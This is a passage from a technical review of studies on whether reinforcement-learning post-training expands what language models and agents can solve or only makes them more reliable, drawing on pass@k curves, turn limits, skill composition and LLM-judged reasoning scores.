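When Oh and colleagues averaged results over the three benchmarks, the base curve for the smallest model of each family did not pass the post-trained one within 128 attempts. For the largest models, it did so at about 22 attempts. On WebShop, the crossover point for the Gemma-4 family fell from beyond 128 attempts for the smallest model to about 3 for the largest. The researchers suggest that small base models lack basic skills, such as writing a tool call that a program can read, and that post-training supplies them. In those cases, post-training raised coverage as well as accuracy.

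### What the Sharpening Tax measures

To compare so many curves, Oh and colleagues reduced each pair to a single number. They first add up how far a model's pass@k curve lies below its final height:

A(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k), for k from 1 to K − 1

They then divide this by its largest possible value, given the model's one-attempt score:

S(K) = A(K) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

The Sharpening Tax is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the post-trained model. A(K) provably equals the average number of failed attempts before the first success, counting a task as zero if the model never solves it within K attempts. A positive tax means that the post-trained model gets less of its success from retrying. Estimates from 8 attempts predicted the ranking of the pairs at 32 attempts with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the measure takes little compute to use.

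At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. A positive tax does not necessarily mean lost coverage, because a model also stops benefiting from retries when it succeeds on the first attempt. Suppose a base model solves half of a benchmark with probability 0.1 per attempt and never solves the rest, while the post-trained model solves 80% on every attempt and never solves the remaining 20%. The base model fails nine times on average before it solves a task, which gives A(128) = 4.5 and S(128) = 0.037. Both values are zero for the post-trained model, so the tax is positive even though post-training raised the share of solvable tasks from 50% to 80%.

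This happened in the real data too. On BFCL, the mid-sized gemma-4-26B-A4B solved 62.5% of tasks within 128 attempts before post-training and 81.0% after it, yet the tax was positive. Oh and colleagues say that a positive tax can reflect either lost coverage or faster success, and they publish the coverage figures separately. I count a lead as clear when the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Those figures give the following totals for the 14 pairs on each benchmark.

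| Benchmark | Positive tax | Base model clearly ahead at k = 128 | No clear difference | Post-trained model clearly ahead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn | 11 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| WebShop | 13 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| ACEBench | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 18 | 11 | 13 |

The base model clearly leads in fewer than half of the cases, and on BFCL the post-trained models usually cover more tasks. So the study shows that post-trained models gain less from retries almost everywhere, but it doesn't show that post-training usually makes fewer tasks solvable. Whether it did depended heavily on the benchmark and model size.

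### Problems chosen because models fail them

On many mathematics benchmarks, base models solve nearly every problem at large k, so these benchmarks can't show whether a trained model can solve more. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from problems that models failed to solve. They began with 53,682 problems from two training collections, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They removed problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, and then those that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved within 16 attempts. From a random sample of the rest, they kept only problems on which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-mini reproduced the listed answer, to guard against errors in the answer key. They then gave 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each problem. For 181 problems, at least one model failed every attempt. For 41 of these,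 every attempt failed for all eleven models they class as base models, which include some distilled ones.

A trained model's expansion rate is the share of problems it solves among those its starting checkpoint failed. The rate was between 5% and 10% for three RLVR models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and 21% for Skywork-OR1-7B. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, reached 59% and 66%.

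The expansion rate, by design, doesn't count problems that a model used to solve and no longer does. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list how many of the 181 problems each model failed, and readers can calculate the losses from those counts.

| Trained model | Type of training | Solved by starting checkpoint | Solved after training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 66 | 39 | 6 | 33 |
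| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | reinforcement learning | 66 | 44 | 9 | 31 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | reinforcement learning | 66 | 39 | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | reinforcement learning | 82 | 78 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | distillation | 69 | 114 | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | distillation | 65 | 129 | 77 | 13 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024, so a second test of the same unchanged model would "gain" some problems and "lose" others. On average the two numbers would be equal, so chance is an unlikely explanation for 6 gained and 33 lost. Chance could account for much more of Skywork's result. Testing this would require running the starting checkpoint again with fresh samples and subtracting its apparent expansion rate from Skywork's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users of the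 benchmark to test the starting checkpoint first, but they count every solved problem in their own results as expansion.

### What released pairs can't settle

Oh and colleagues studied models whose developers haven't fully disclosed their training recipes. Post-training may have combined fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in unknown proportions. For this reason, Oh and colleagues call their analysis observational. Their results describe post-training as a whole and, unlike the SimpleRL-Zoo comparisons, can't show that RLVR caused a loss of coverage. In experiments where researchers control the training, some agents have shown the opposite result.

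The interface also affects the comparison. Base models have no built-in format for conversations or tool calls, so Oh and colleagues wrote a special harness for them and ran the post-trained models with each benchmark's standard setup. On BFCL, six of the eight base models tested never succeeded without the harness, and it raised average pass@32 from 15% to 49%. The harness could also change which model scored higher. On WebShop, the gemma-4-31B base model scored 39% at 32 attempts without the harness and 78% with it, while its post-trained counterpart scored 52%.

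Giving each model the interface that suits it is a reasonable way to measure what it can do, but the standard setup wasn't always better for post-trained models. On ACEBench, the post-trained Qwen2.5-32B solved 87.6% of tasks at 32 attempts in the standard setup and 93.7% in the harness. In the main results, its base model solved 94.4% at 128 attempts and the post-trained model solved 87.9%. Most of that gap might disappear if both used the harness.

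Oh and colleagues also switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it acts. They wanted to treat all families alike, and they counted attempts rather than tokens, so a thinking model would have received extra computation in every attempt. As a result, they didn't test several of these models in the mode their developers built for hard problems. When they did turn thinking on for two large models on BFCL, both improved, but the base models still caught up at large k. This is some evidence that the result also holds with thinking on, though it covers only two models and one benchmark.

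Pre-training data is harder to check. If it included a problem and its solution, the base model may reproduce the solution once in several hundred attempts, and pass@k will count the problem as one the model can solve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided one large collection because it was in the pre-training data of the Qwen2.5-Math models, and they acknowledge that one of the two collections they used may also have been in models' training data. That collection has the same name and developers as one of the trained models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, so this model may have been trained on some of the test problems, though it gained only six.

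Even with all of this controlled for, a model with less varied outputs can have a lower pass@k at large k although it reasons better. Suppose that each problem on a benchmark can be solved by exactly one of ten methods. The base model picks a method at random and carries it out correctly half the time, so it solves any given problem with probability 0.05. The trained model picks the right method for 90% of the problems and always carries it out correctly, but it makes the same choice on every attempt. It is better at both parts of the task and scores 90% on one attempt, against 5% for the base model. But its score stays at 90% however many attempts it gets, and the base model has the higher pass@k once k reaches 45.

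## Training experiments that test for new capability

Researchers who run the training can keep the exact starting checkpoint and choose which problems the model trains on. Most reports of new capability come from experiments like this. These experiments are small, mostly with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and no more than 128 attempts per problem. They usually control only the last stage of training, and all but one of the main experiments below start from models whose pre-training text is unknown to outsiders.

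### Attempts and turns

An agent works in turns, taking an action such as a search or a tool call in each one and then receiving the result. Its score therefore depends on how many turns it gets as well as how many attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T turns. Evaluators estimate it by applying the pass@k formula separately at each turn limit. Some problems require a minimum number of turns, however many attempts the agent gets. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then search for that person. With one search, extra attempts help only if the model can supply the rest from memory or by guessing.

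Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two articles. They then tested it on 100 new film-director questions, allowing 64 attempts of up to five turns on each. The starting checkpoint solved 77 questions. The trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. With a single attempt, the trained model was slightly worse, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the trained model ahead on a single attempt and behind on many.

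Six changed questions are not much evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that the training had not covered, the trained model gained three and lost three. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. A copy of the starting checkpoint fine-tuned on worked examples for the same 200 questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. This suggests that reinforcement learning preserved coverage better than supervised fine-tuning here, but it doesn't show a gain over the starting checkpoint.

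The paper defines expansion as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. It then attributes the gain to reweighting strategies the starting model already had. These two statements conflict, because reweighting can only raise a probability that was already above zero. At most, the result shows that training expanded the set of problems the model can solve within 64 attempts.

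### Agents that recover from mistakes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues used the same measure on a wider range of tasks. They started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which they call base models, but both had probably already been post-trained, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues list models with these names as distilled. The four main tasks were FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes; DeepCoder-MT, where it writes a program, sees the test results and revises; InterCode-SQL, where it queries a database; and BFCL, a function-calling benchmark.

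The trained models outperformed their starting checkpoints on all four tasks at every number of attempts up to 128. The result also held for command-line tasks, two other training algorithms (PPO and GiGPO), and two models from other families.

However, the lead depended on the turn limit. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the GRPO-trained models led their starting checkpoints with eight attempts.

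| Task (full turn limit) | 4B, quarter of the turns | 4B, all turns | 8B, quarter of the turns | 8B, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | −1.6 | +10.8 | −2.1 | +19.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | −4.8 | +10.7 | −11.3 | +9.7 |
| BFCL (24) | −0.5 | +3.8 | −1.0 | +7.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 0.0 | +12.5 | −2.8 | +8.6 |

Some tasks become impossible with so few turns, for example when the shortest path across the grid is longer than the limit. Zhu and colleagues calculated the highest possible score at each limit, and both models scored well below it, so the impossible tasks don't explain the missing lead.

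The dependence on turns comes partly from the training recipe, in which the models practised only with the full limit. Zhu and colleagues also tested a variant called BudgetMix, which picks a random limit for each group of practice attempts, between a tenth of the turns and all of them. The 4B model trained this way led its starting checkpoint by 7.3 points on FrozenLake with a quarter of the turns, and did slightly better than the ordinary GRPO model with all of them. Ordinary PPO training also kept a lead on FrozenLake at the short limit, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model dependent on having more turns.

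To see what had improved, Zhu and colleagues put both 4B models in identical situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. Half the situations came from each model's attempts. They scored each action by its exact value on FrozenLake, and by the share of unit tests the new program passed on DeepCoder-MT. The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, and its average action was no better than the starting checkpoint's.

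The trained model did better than the starting checkpoint just after a mistake. It chose the better action in 65.7% of such situations on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued from there to the end of the task, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake, against 38.6% for the starting checkpoint, and 38.5% of the time on DeepCoder-MT, against 22.9%. The researchers created these mistakes artificially, by making a random move that lengthened the route on FrozenLake and by having a smaller model damage the program on DeepCoder-MT. On BFCL they used real failed tool calls, and the trained model corrected 41.4% of them on its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting checkpoint.

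Recovering from mistakes uses up turns, so an agent that wanders and corrects itself can do well with 70 turns and badly with a quarter as many. This is consistent with the table. The scoring of FrozenLake moves is too. Each further move takes 5% off the value of the goal, so a detour counts as a worse action even if the agent still arrives.

Better recovery from mistakes can also raise coverage a lot. Suppose a task needs 60 correct actions and an agent slips on each one with probability 0.1. If every slip makes the attempt fail, the agent succeeds in 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.18%, of attempts and has about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If training teaches it to recover from half its slips, without improving its first choice at each step, it succeeds in 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, of attempts and almost always succeeds at least once in 128.

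### Plausible steps, improbable attempts

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the starting checkpoint was to produce the trained model's actions on command-line tasks. They calculated each action's negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the starting checkpoint gives it. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the starting checkpoint's own. The difference of 1.95 means that the starting checkpoint gave a typical action of the trained model about one-seventh the probability it gave a typical action of its own.

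A factor of seven hardly matters for a single action, since a few more attempts would make up for it. Over 20 actions, though, it compounds to 7²⁰, or nearly 10¹⁷. The starting checkpoint might well take each individual step but would practically never produce the whole sequence.

For whole attempts, Zhu and colleagues added up a log-likelihood ratio over the turns:

LLR = Σ [log π_trained(r_t | h_t) − log π_start(r_t | h_t)]

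Here r_t is everything the model writes in turn t, including its reasoning, and h_t is the history up to that point. The sum was about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the starting checkpoint's. A value of 228 means the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely to write that exact transcript. Among attempts of similar length, the difference was still 186.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The ratio averaged over a model's own outputs is a KL divergence, which can never be negative. The average over successful attempts alone must also be positive if the trained model succeeds more often. A model could have a large ratio even if training mainly taught it to phrase its reasoning differently. The ratio also describes one exact text, but a task may have countless successful transcripts, and the starting checkpoint needs to produce only one. The analysis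 explains how coverage could expand, but the evidence that it did comes from the pass@k curves.

### Opposite results on the same game

Oh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about agents. Their study shares two benchmarks with Zhu and colleagues' study. On BFCL, the results conflict less than the two summaries suggest, because most of the post-trained models that Oh and colleagues tested also covered more tasks than their base models did.

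The FrozenLake results are harder to reconcile, because both groups ran their own reinforcement learning on that task. Oh and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged five runs of 200 training steps. One-attempt success rose from 26.3% to about 64% with either PPO or GRPO. With 128 attempts, coverage fell from 89.1% to 74.1% with PPO and to 77.8% with GRPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, coverage fell from 76.6% to about 55% with both algorithms. Zhu and colleagues used the same two algorithms on FrozenLake and saw no such fall.

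Neither study tested what causes the difference, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely explanation seems to be the starting checkpoint. If the Qwen3 models had already been through reasoning training, that training may have narrowed their range of outputs, leaving less coverage for another round to remove. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct covered nearly 90% of the grids before training, so its coverage could fall a long way.

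The choice of checkpoint may also matter. For GRPO, Oh and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation success in each run, which could favour reliability over coverage. Zhu and colleagues allowed 70 turns, which would help agents whose main strength is recovery. Their sampling settings (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9) also remove rare tokens, which probably lowers the starting checkpoint's score most at large k. But Yue and colleagues used similar settings and still found crossovers, so sampling can't be the whole explanation.

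Oh and colleagues showed that the training recipe affects the results. They changed only the temperature of the practice attempts, raising it on problems the model kept failing and lowering it on problems it had mastered. With this change, coverage was 80.0% instead of 74.1% after PPO on FrozenLake, and 72.5% instead of 55.3% after GRPO on Sokoban. One-attempt success also rose, but coverage stayed below the starting checkpoint's in every case. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train the same checkpoint on the same grids with both groups' recipes, then publish the number of successes on each grid at several turn limits.

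### When supervised training comes first

Researchers can study the history of the starting checkpoint more easily if they also control pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained these checkpoints on grade-school mathematics with GRPO alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem.

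GRPO applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Even after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. Applied after fine-tuning, GRPO still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is largely an artefact of fine-tuning.

But fine-tuning had itself raised pass@32 considerably. For checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pre-training, direct GRPO ended with about the same pass@32 as fine-tuning followed by GRPO, where the gain had already come from fine-tuning. An evaluator who measured only the GRPO stage would report expansion for direct GRPO and sharpening for GRPO after fine-tuning, although the final models had similar coverage. Bansal and colleagues plausibly suggest that the gain came before GRPO on the second route because fine-tuning had already shown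 the model solutions to the questions that GRPO then used. With about 23 solutions per question instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat direct GRPO at 8 and 32 attempts.

Pre-training checkpoints got eight worked examples in their prompts because they couldn't reliably follow instructions, while the trained models got none. Those checkpoints did best with eight, so the comparison isn't unfair to them, but some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. Bansal and colleagues also left out early runs that failed to improve, so their early results show what direct GRPO can do but don't show how often it works.

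A limit of 32 attempts is low too, since many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found took more attempts than that to appear. They also saw coverage fall after applying GRPO directly to Qwen2.5 base models, so coverage can fall without a separate fine-tuning stage, even if that stage makes a fall more likely.

On harder, competition-style problems, direct GRPO did worse than fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues tried a 4-billion-parameter model, which started from a higher score but gained no more from GRPO than the smaller model. When they instead kept the smaller model and added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to its pre-training, the gain from GRPO was much larger. The benefit of reinforcement learning thus depended heavily on pre-training.

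### Help from a teacher, or longer training

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the model a few solutions to get a training signal from problems on which every attempt fails. Each of the three rounds begins with 256 attempts at every training problem. They then choose ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it narrowly fails to solve, and fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to those 20. Finally, they train it with GRPO on problems near the limit of its ability.

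The method was tested on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both base and tuned, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The largest budget is higher than in most of the other experiments, and the gain covers several model families. But the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone, because the models also received a teacher's solutions. The main comparison doesn't include a model that received those solutions without the GRPO stage, so it can't show how much each contributed.

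Some of the starting scores also look wrong. Qwen3-8B scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23.3% with 256, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 46.7% with 256. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached only 16.7%. The set-up may have cut off the long answers that newer reasoning models write, in which case part of the improvement would come from learning to finish within the limit. The paper's counts of unsolved problems also don't fully match its percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper counts 86.

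*ProRL* (2025) took the simpler approach of training with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and reported that this expanded what the model could solve. But Yang tested the ProRL model and found losses as well as gains, so longer training may have added some solutions while removing others.

### Combining familiar skills

A new test problem may still need only a familiar method. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the game Countdown, in which a program can check the method as well as the answer. The player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can reach 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park and colleagues converted every solution into a tree of operations and grouped those that do the same calculation into patterns such as A/B + C.

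In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of puzzles with six. These puzzles were longer than any in training, but a model might solve them by repeating the same steps more times.

A second test made that less likely. Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from training. The starting model could already write such expressions but very rarely solved a puzzle with one, even with 512 times the training budget. When trained on the other puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the removed patterns correctly, first with three numbers and then with four.

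This is the most direct evidence of expansion among these experiments, because it combines heavy sampling from the starting model with a method missing from the training set. The model learned when to use an expression that it could already write. The missing pattern can get back into training through puzzles that have solutions of both kinds (4 − 2 + 3 and 4 ÷ 2 + 3 both make 5), so a strict version of the test has to exclude those as well. Park and colleagues discarded unstable runs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they used the checkpoint just before the training reward began to fall.

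Other experiments on combining skills have produced conflicting results. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to nest functions that transform strings of text. *Select and Improve* (2026) notes that its results are in tension with this finding. It trained models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped considerably if earlier supervised training had included chains of two, and not at all if the model had seen the problems only one at a time. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both.

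He et al. compared the two kinds of training by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct either on single operations, such as inserting one value into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved performance on both, while training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences, especially when the model had to switch between different operations.

This is probably because reinforcement learning needs some successful combinations to reinforce, though this is an inference. Park and colleagues trained their model on combined operations throughout and left out only certain arrangements of them. A model trained on each skill separately may fail every attempt at a long chain and so get no training signal. The comparisons by He and colleagues measure accuracy, not coverage over many attempts, so they show what training made reliable but not what the starting models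 could do occasionally.

### Evidence for a claim of new capability

To claim that training added a capability, evaluators should give the starting checkpoint the same number of attempts, verifier, token limit, and turn limit as the trained model. For agents, they should report the turn limit with any score at k attempts, because the lead of Zhu and colleagues' GRPO-trained models disappeared at a quarter of the turns. If the starting checkpoint needs a different prompt, evaluators can try several prompts on both models and report the best result for each.

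The claim should also give an upper bound on the starting checkpoint's success rate. Zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 4.6%. The starting checkpoint may therefore answer each of Zhai and colleagues' five new questions once in 30 attempts. "Below 0.1% per attempt before training and 20% after it" is a much stronger statement than "previously unsolved", and it also shows how many fewer attempts a solution now takes. Running the starting checkpoint again would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

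Claims that training added no new capability need the same care. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can solve, after pass@64 for a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a benchmark of 30 problems, that would be a drop from 20 solved problems to 19.

The test tasks should require something missing from training, as in the Countdown experiment, and not just new numbers in a familiar problem. If the trained model solves only five or ten problems that the starting checkpoint could not, the evaluator can read every successful attempt and check that the working supports the answer. It would also help to give the starting checkpoint the first few steps of each new solution. If it can usually finish from there, training may have taught the model only how to begin.

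## Correct answers reached by guessing or faulty reasoning

On most mathematics benchmarks, the verifier compares only the final answer with an answer key. A model that guesses the right number, or makes two mistakes that cancel out, gets the same credit as one that solves the problem. Lucky answers are rare, so they barely affect a one-attempt score. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if even one attempt gets the right answer, so with hundreds of attempts, lucky answers could put a base model ahead of a trained one even if it can't solve more problems.

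### What blind guessing achieves

If a problem has m equally likely answers and each attempt picks one at random, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

| Possible answers (m) | k = 10 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 29% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 1,000 (AIME) | 1% | 6% | 12% | 64% |

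AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser who attempts a problem 1,024 times will get it right about once on average. One success in 1,024 attempts is therefore no evidence that a model can solve the problem. Five successes would be evidence, since a blind guesser gets at least five on only 0.4% of problems.

The formula shows how large the problem can get, but not how much of a particular model's score is luck, because real models don't guess blindly. A model that works out that the answer is an even number below 100 has 50 candidates left, and picking among them at random finds the right one within 64 attempts 73% of the time. A model that tends to repeat the same wrong answer does worse than blind guessing.

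Guessing can also favour the base model. Suppose neither model can solve a problem, but the base model's answers vary enough that one in 500 is right by chance. The base model then has an 87% chance of getting credit within 1,024 attempts, while a trained model that always gives the same wrong answer gets none. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that flawed solutions with correct answers inflate pass@k more than other scores.

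Blind guessing can't explain every problem lost after training, though. In the example from Yang described earlier, the base model solved the lost AIME problem in 14 of 128 attempts, while blind guessing would produce about 0.13 correct answers on average. The model must have used some method to reach those 14 answers, but the count doesn't show whether the method was sound.

### Requiring sound reasoning as well

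*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter score called CoT-Pass@K. An attempt succeeds only if the answer is correct and the chain of thought (CoT), the working a model writes before its answer, is sound. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c counts only the attempts that meet both conditions.

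There were too many solutions for people to read, so the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one three times. They reported results under three rules, which accept a solution if at least one, at least two or all three verdicts are favourable.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it with RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k, the base model eventually overtook the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model led at every k on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model could not have memorised its answers.

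On an AIME 2024 problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square but still reached the correct answer, 480. The stricter score excludes such answers.

The result was much weaker outside AIME. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model also found solutions that the judge accepted, so training made less difference. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues also tested Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose training started from a distilled model, and found no clear gap at large k even on AIME. The evidence for a lead at every k therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 problems.

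The paper also proves that rewarding correct answers makes sound working more likely, provided that sound working leads to the right answer more often than faulty working does. But the share of correct answers with sound working need not rise. The ideal training described earlier multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so on any one problem the ratio of sound to lucky solutions stays the same. A better ratio has to come from learning across problems, where a sound method succeeds more often than a lucky one.

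When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the judge approved a growing share of the correct solutions. But even after 400 steps, the median share was only about 70% on the training questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. So trained models also reach correct answers through reasoning that the judge rejects.

### Whether the judge notices mistakes

The reliability of CoT-Pass@K depends on its judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this judge and two larger ones. They collected 720 solutions with correct answers, which two Qwen3.5 models had written for problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They then made four damaged copies of each solution. Each judge assessed every version three times, and the table shows how often at least two of the three verdicts were favourable.

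| Version of the solution | DeepSeek 8B (the original judge) | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle of the working | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the working deleted | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the middle of the working did not affect any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but accepted more of them when the working contained the same wrong value. This suggests they were checking whether the working and answer agreed more than whether the steps were valid. The original judge accepted most wrong answers.

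Asking the judge three times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. Under the strictest rule, which requires three favourable verdicts, the original judge accepted 42% of solutions with the changed number and only 36% of unedited ones.

These edits were mild, however. The solutions were typically thousands of tokens long, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed number. A judge could reasonably treat some of these changes as typos and still detect that a solution had confused a rhombus with a square. The judges' approval rates also reflected real differences between models. Qwen3.6-35B approved 62% of the correct-answer solutions from older Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models. With 64 attempts, requiring its approval lowered the score by 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones.

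An overly lenient judge can't easily explain the trained model's lead on AIME. If a judge accepts 30% of lucky solutions, a problem with ten lucky solutions still gets credit 97% of the time. Leniency therefore makes CoT-Pass@K behave like ordinary pass@k at large k, which would tend to hide the trained model's lead. To create a false lead, the judge would have to reject the base model's sound solutions more often than the trained model's, perhaps because the base model's are shorter or less tidy.

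Such a bias is possible. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that smaller models tried as proof checkers were either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models. Wen and colleagues looked for wrongful rejections by reading solutions to problems where the base model had a few correct answers and the judge had rejected all of them. They agreed with the judge, but they give examples rather than an error rate. A stronger test would have people grade a random sample from both models without knowing which model wrote each solution.

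The judge's token limit can also distort the score. When Taşaltı and colleagues used a Gemma-4 model to judge long solutions from Qwen3.5 models, the judge ran out of tokens on 33% to 54% of its judgements on the competition benchmarks, and an unfinished judgement did not count as approval. Requiring approval lowered the score at 64 attempts by 5.7 points with this judge, but by only 1.4 points when Qwen3.6-35B judged the same solutions. Counting unfinished judgements as approvals removed almost all of the 5.7-point drop.

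### Solutions checked by hand

Yue and colleagues manually checked solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky answers should matter most. They looked for at least one correct solution with sound reasoning.

| Benchmark | Base model: problems with a sound solution | Trained model: problems with a sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
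| AIME 2024 (after filtering) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

A seventh AIME problem was left out for the base model because its working skipped steps, making it unclear whether it was sound. Each model had a sound solution for 7 of the 8 image problems.

The GSM8K result is good evidence that the base model's rare successes there mostly came from valid reasoning. But GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the argument is mainly about harder ones. For five out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

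The AIME check also left out the problems that were easiest to guess. The researchers first asked the base model for answers without any working, and removed the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. This cut the set from 30 problems to 18. The filter makes sense for testing whether a crossover survives without easy guesses, and the two models' curves followed a similar pattern on the remaining problems. But because the hand check excluded the filtered problems, it can't show how much guessing contributed to the scores on all 30.

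People also disagree about what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues present as correct a base model's solution to a problem about residents who own up to four kinds of item. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. Counting the problem as solved is defensible because the method is valid, but a judge told to reject any solution with a calculation error should reject this one.

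Checking only the most doubtful cases raises the measured rate of faulty reasoning, whereas filtering out easy guesses lowers it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva model, examined right answers that had appeared only once among many samples, because these were the least certain. It estimated that about 70% of them were genuine, but 90% of the solved problems had more than one correct sample. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions on which all of a weaker model's correct answers had faulty working. On these, 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers also had faulty working, as did 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29. Neither result shows how often correct answers on an ordinary benchmark have faulty working.

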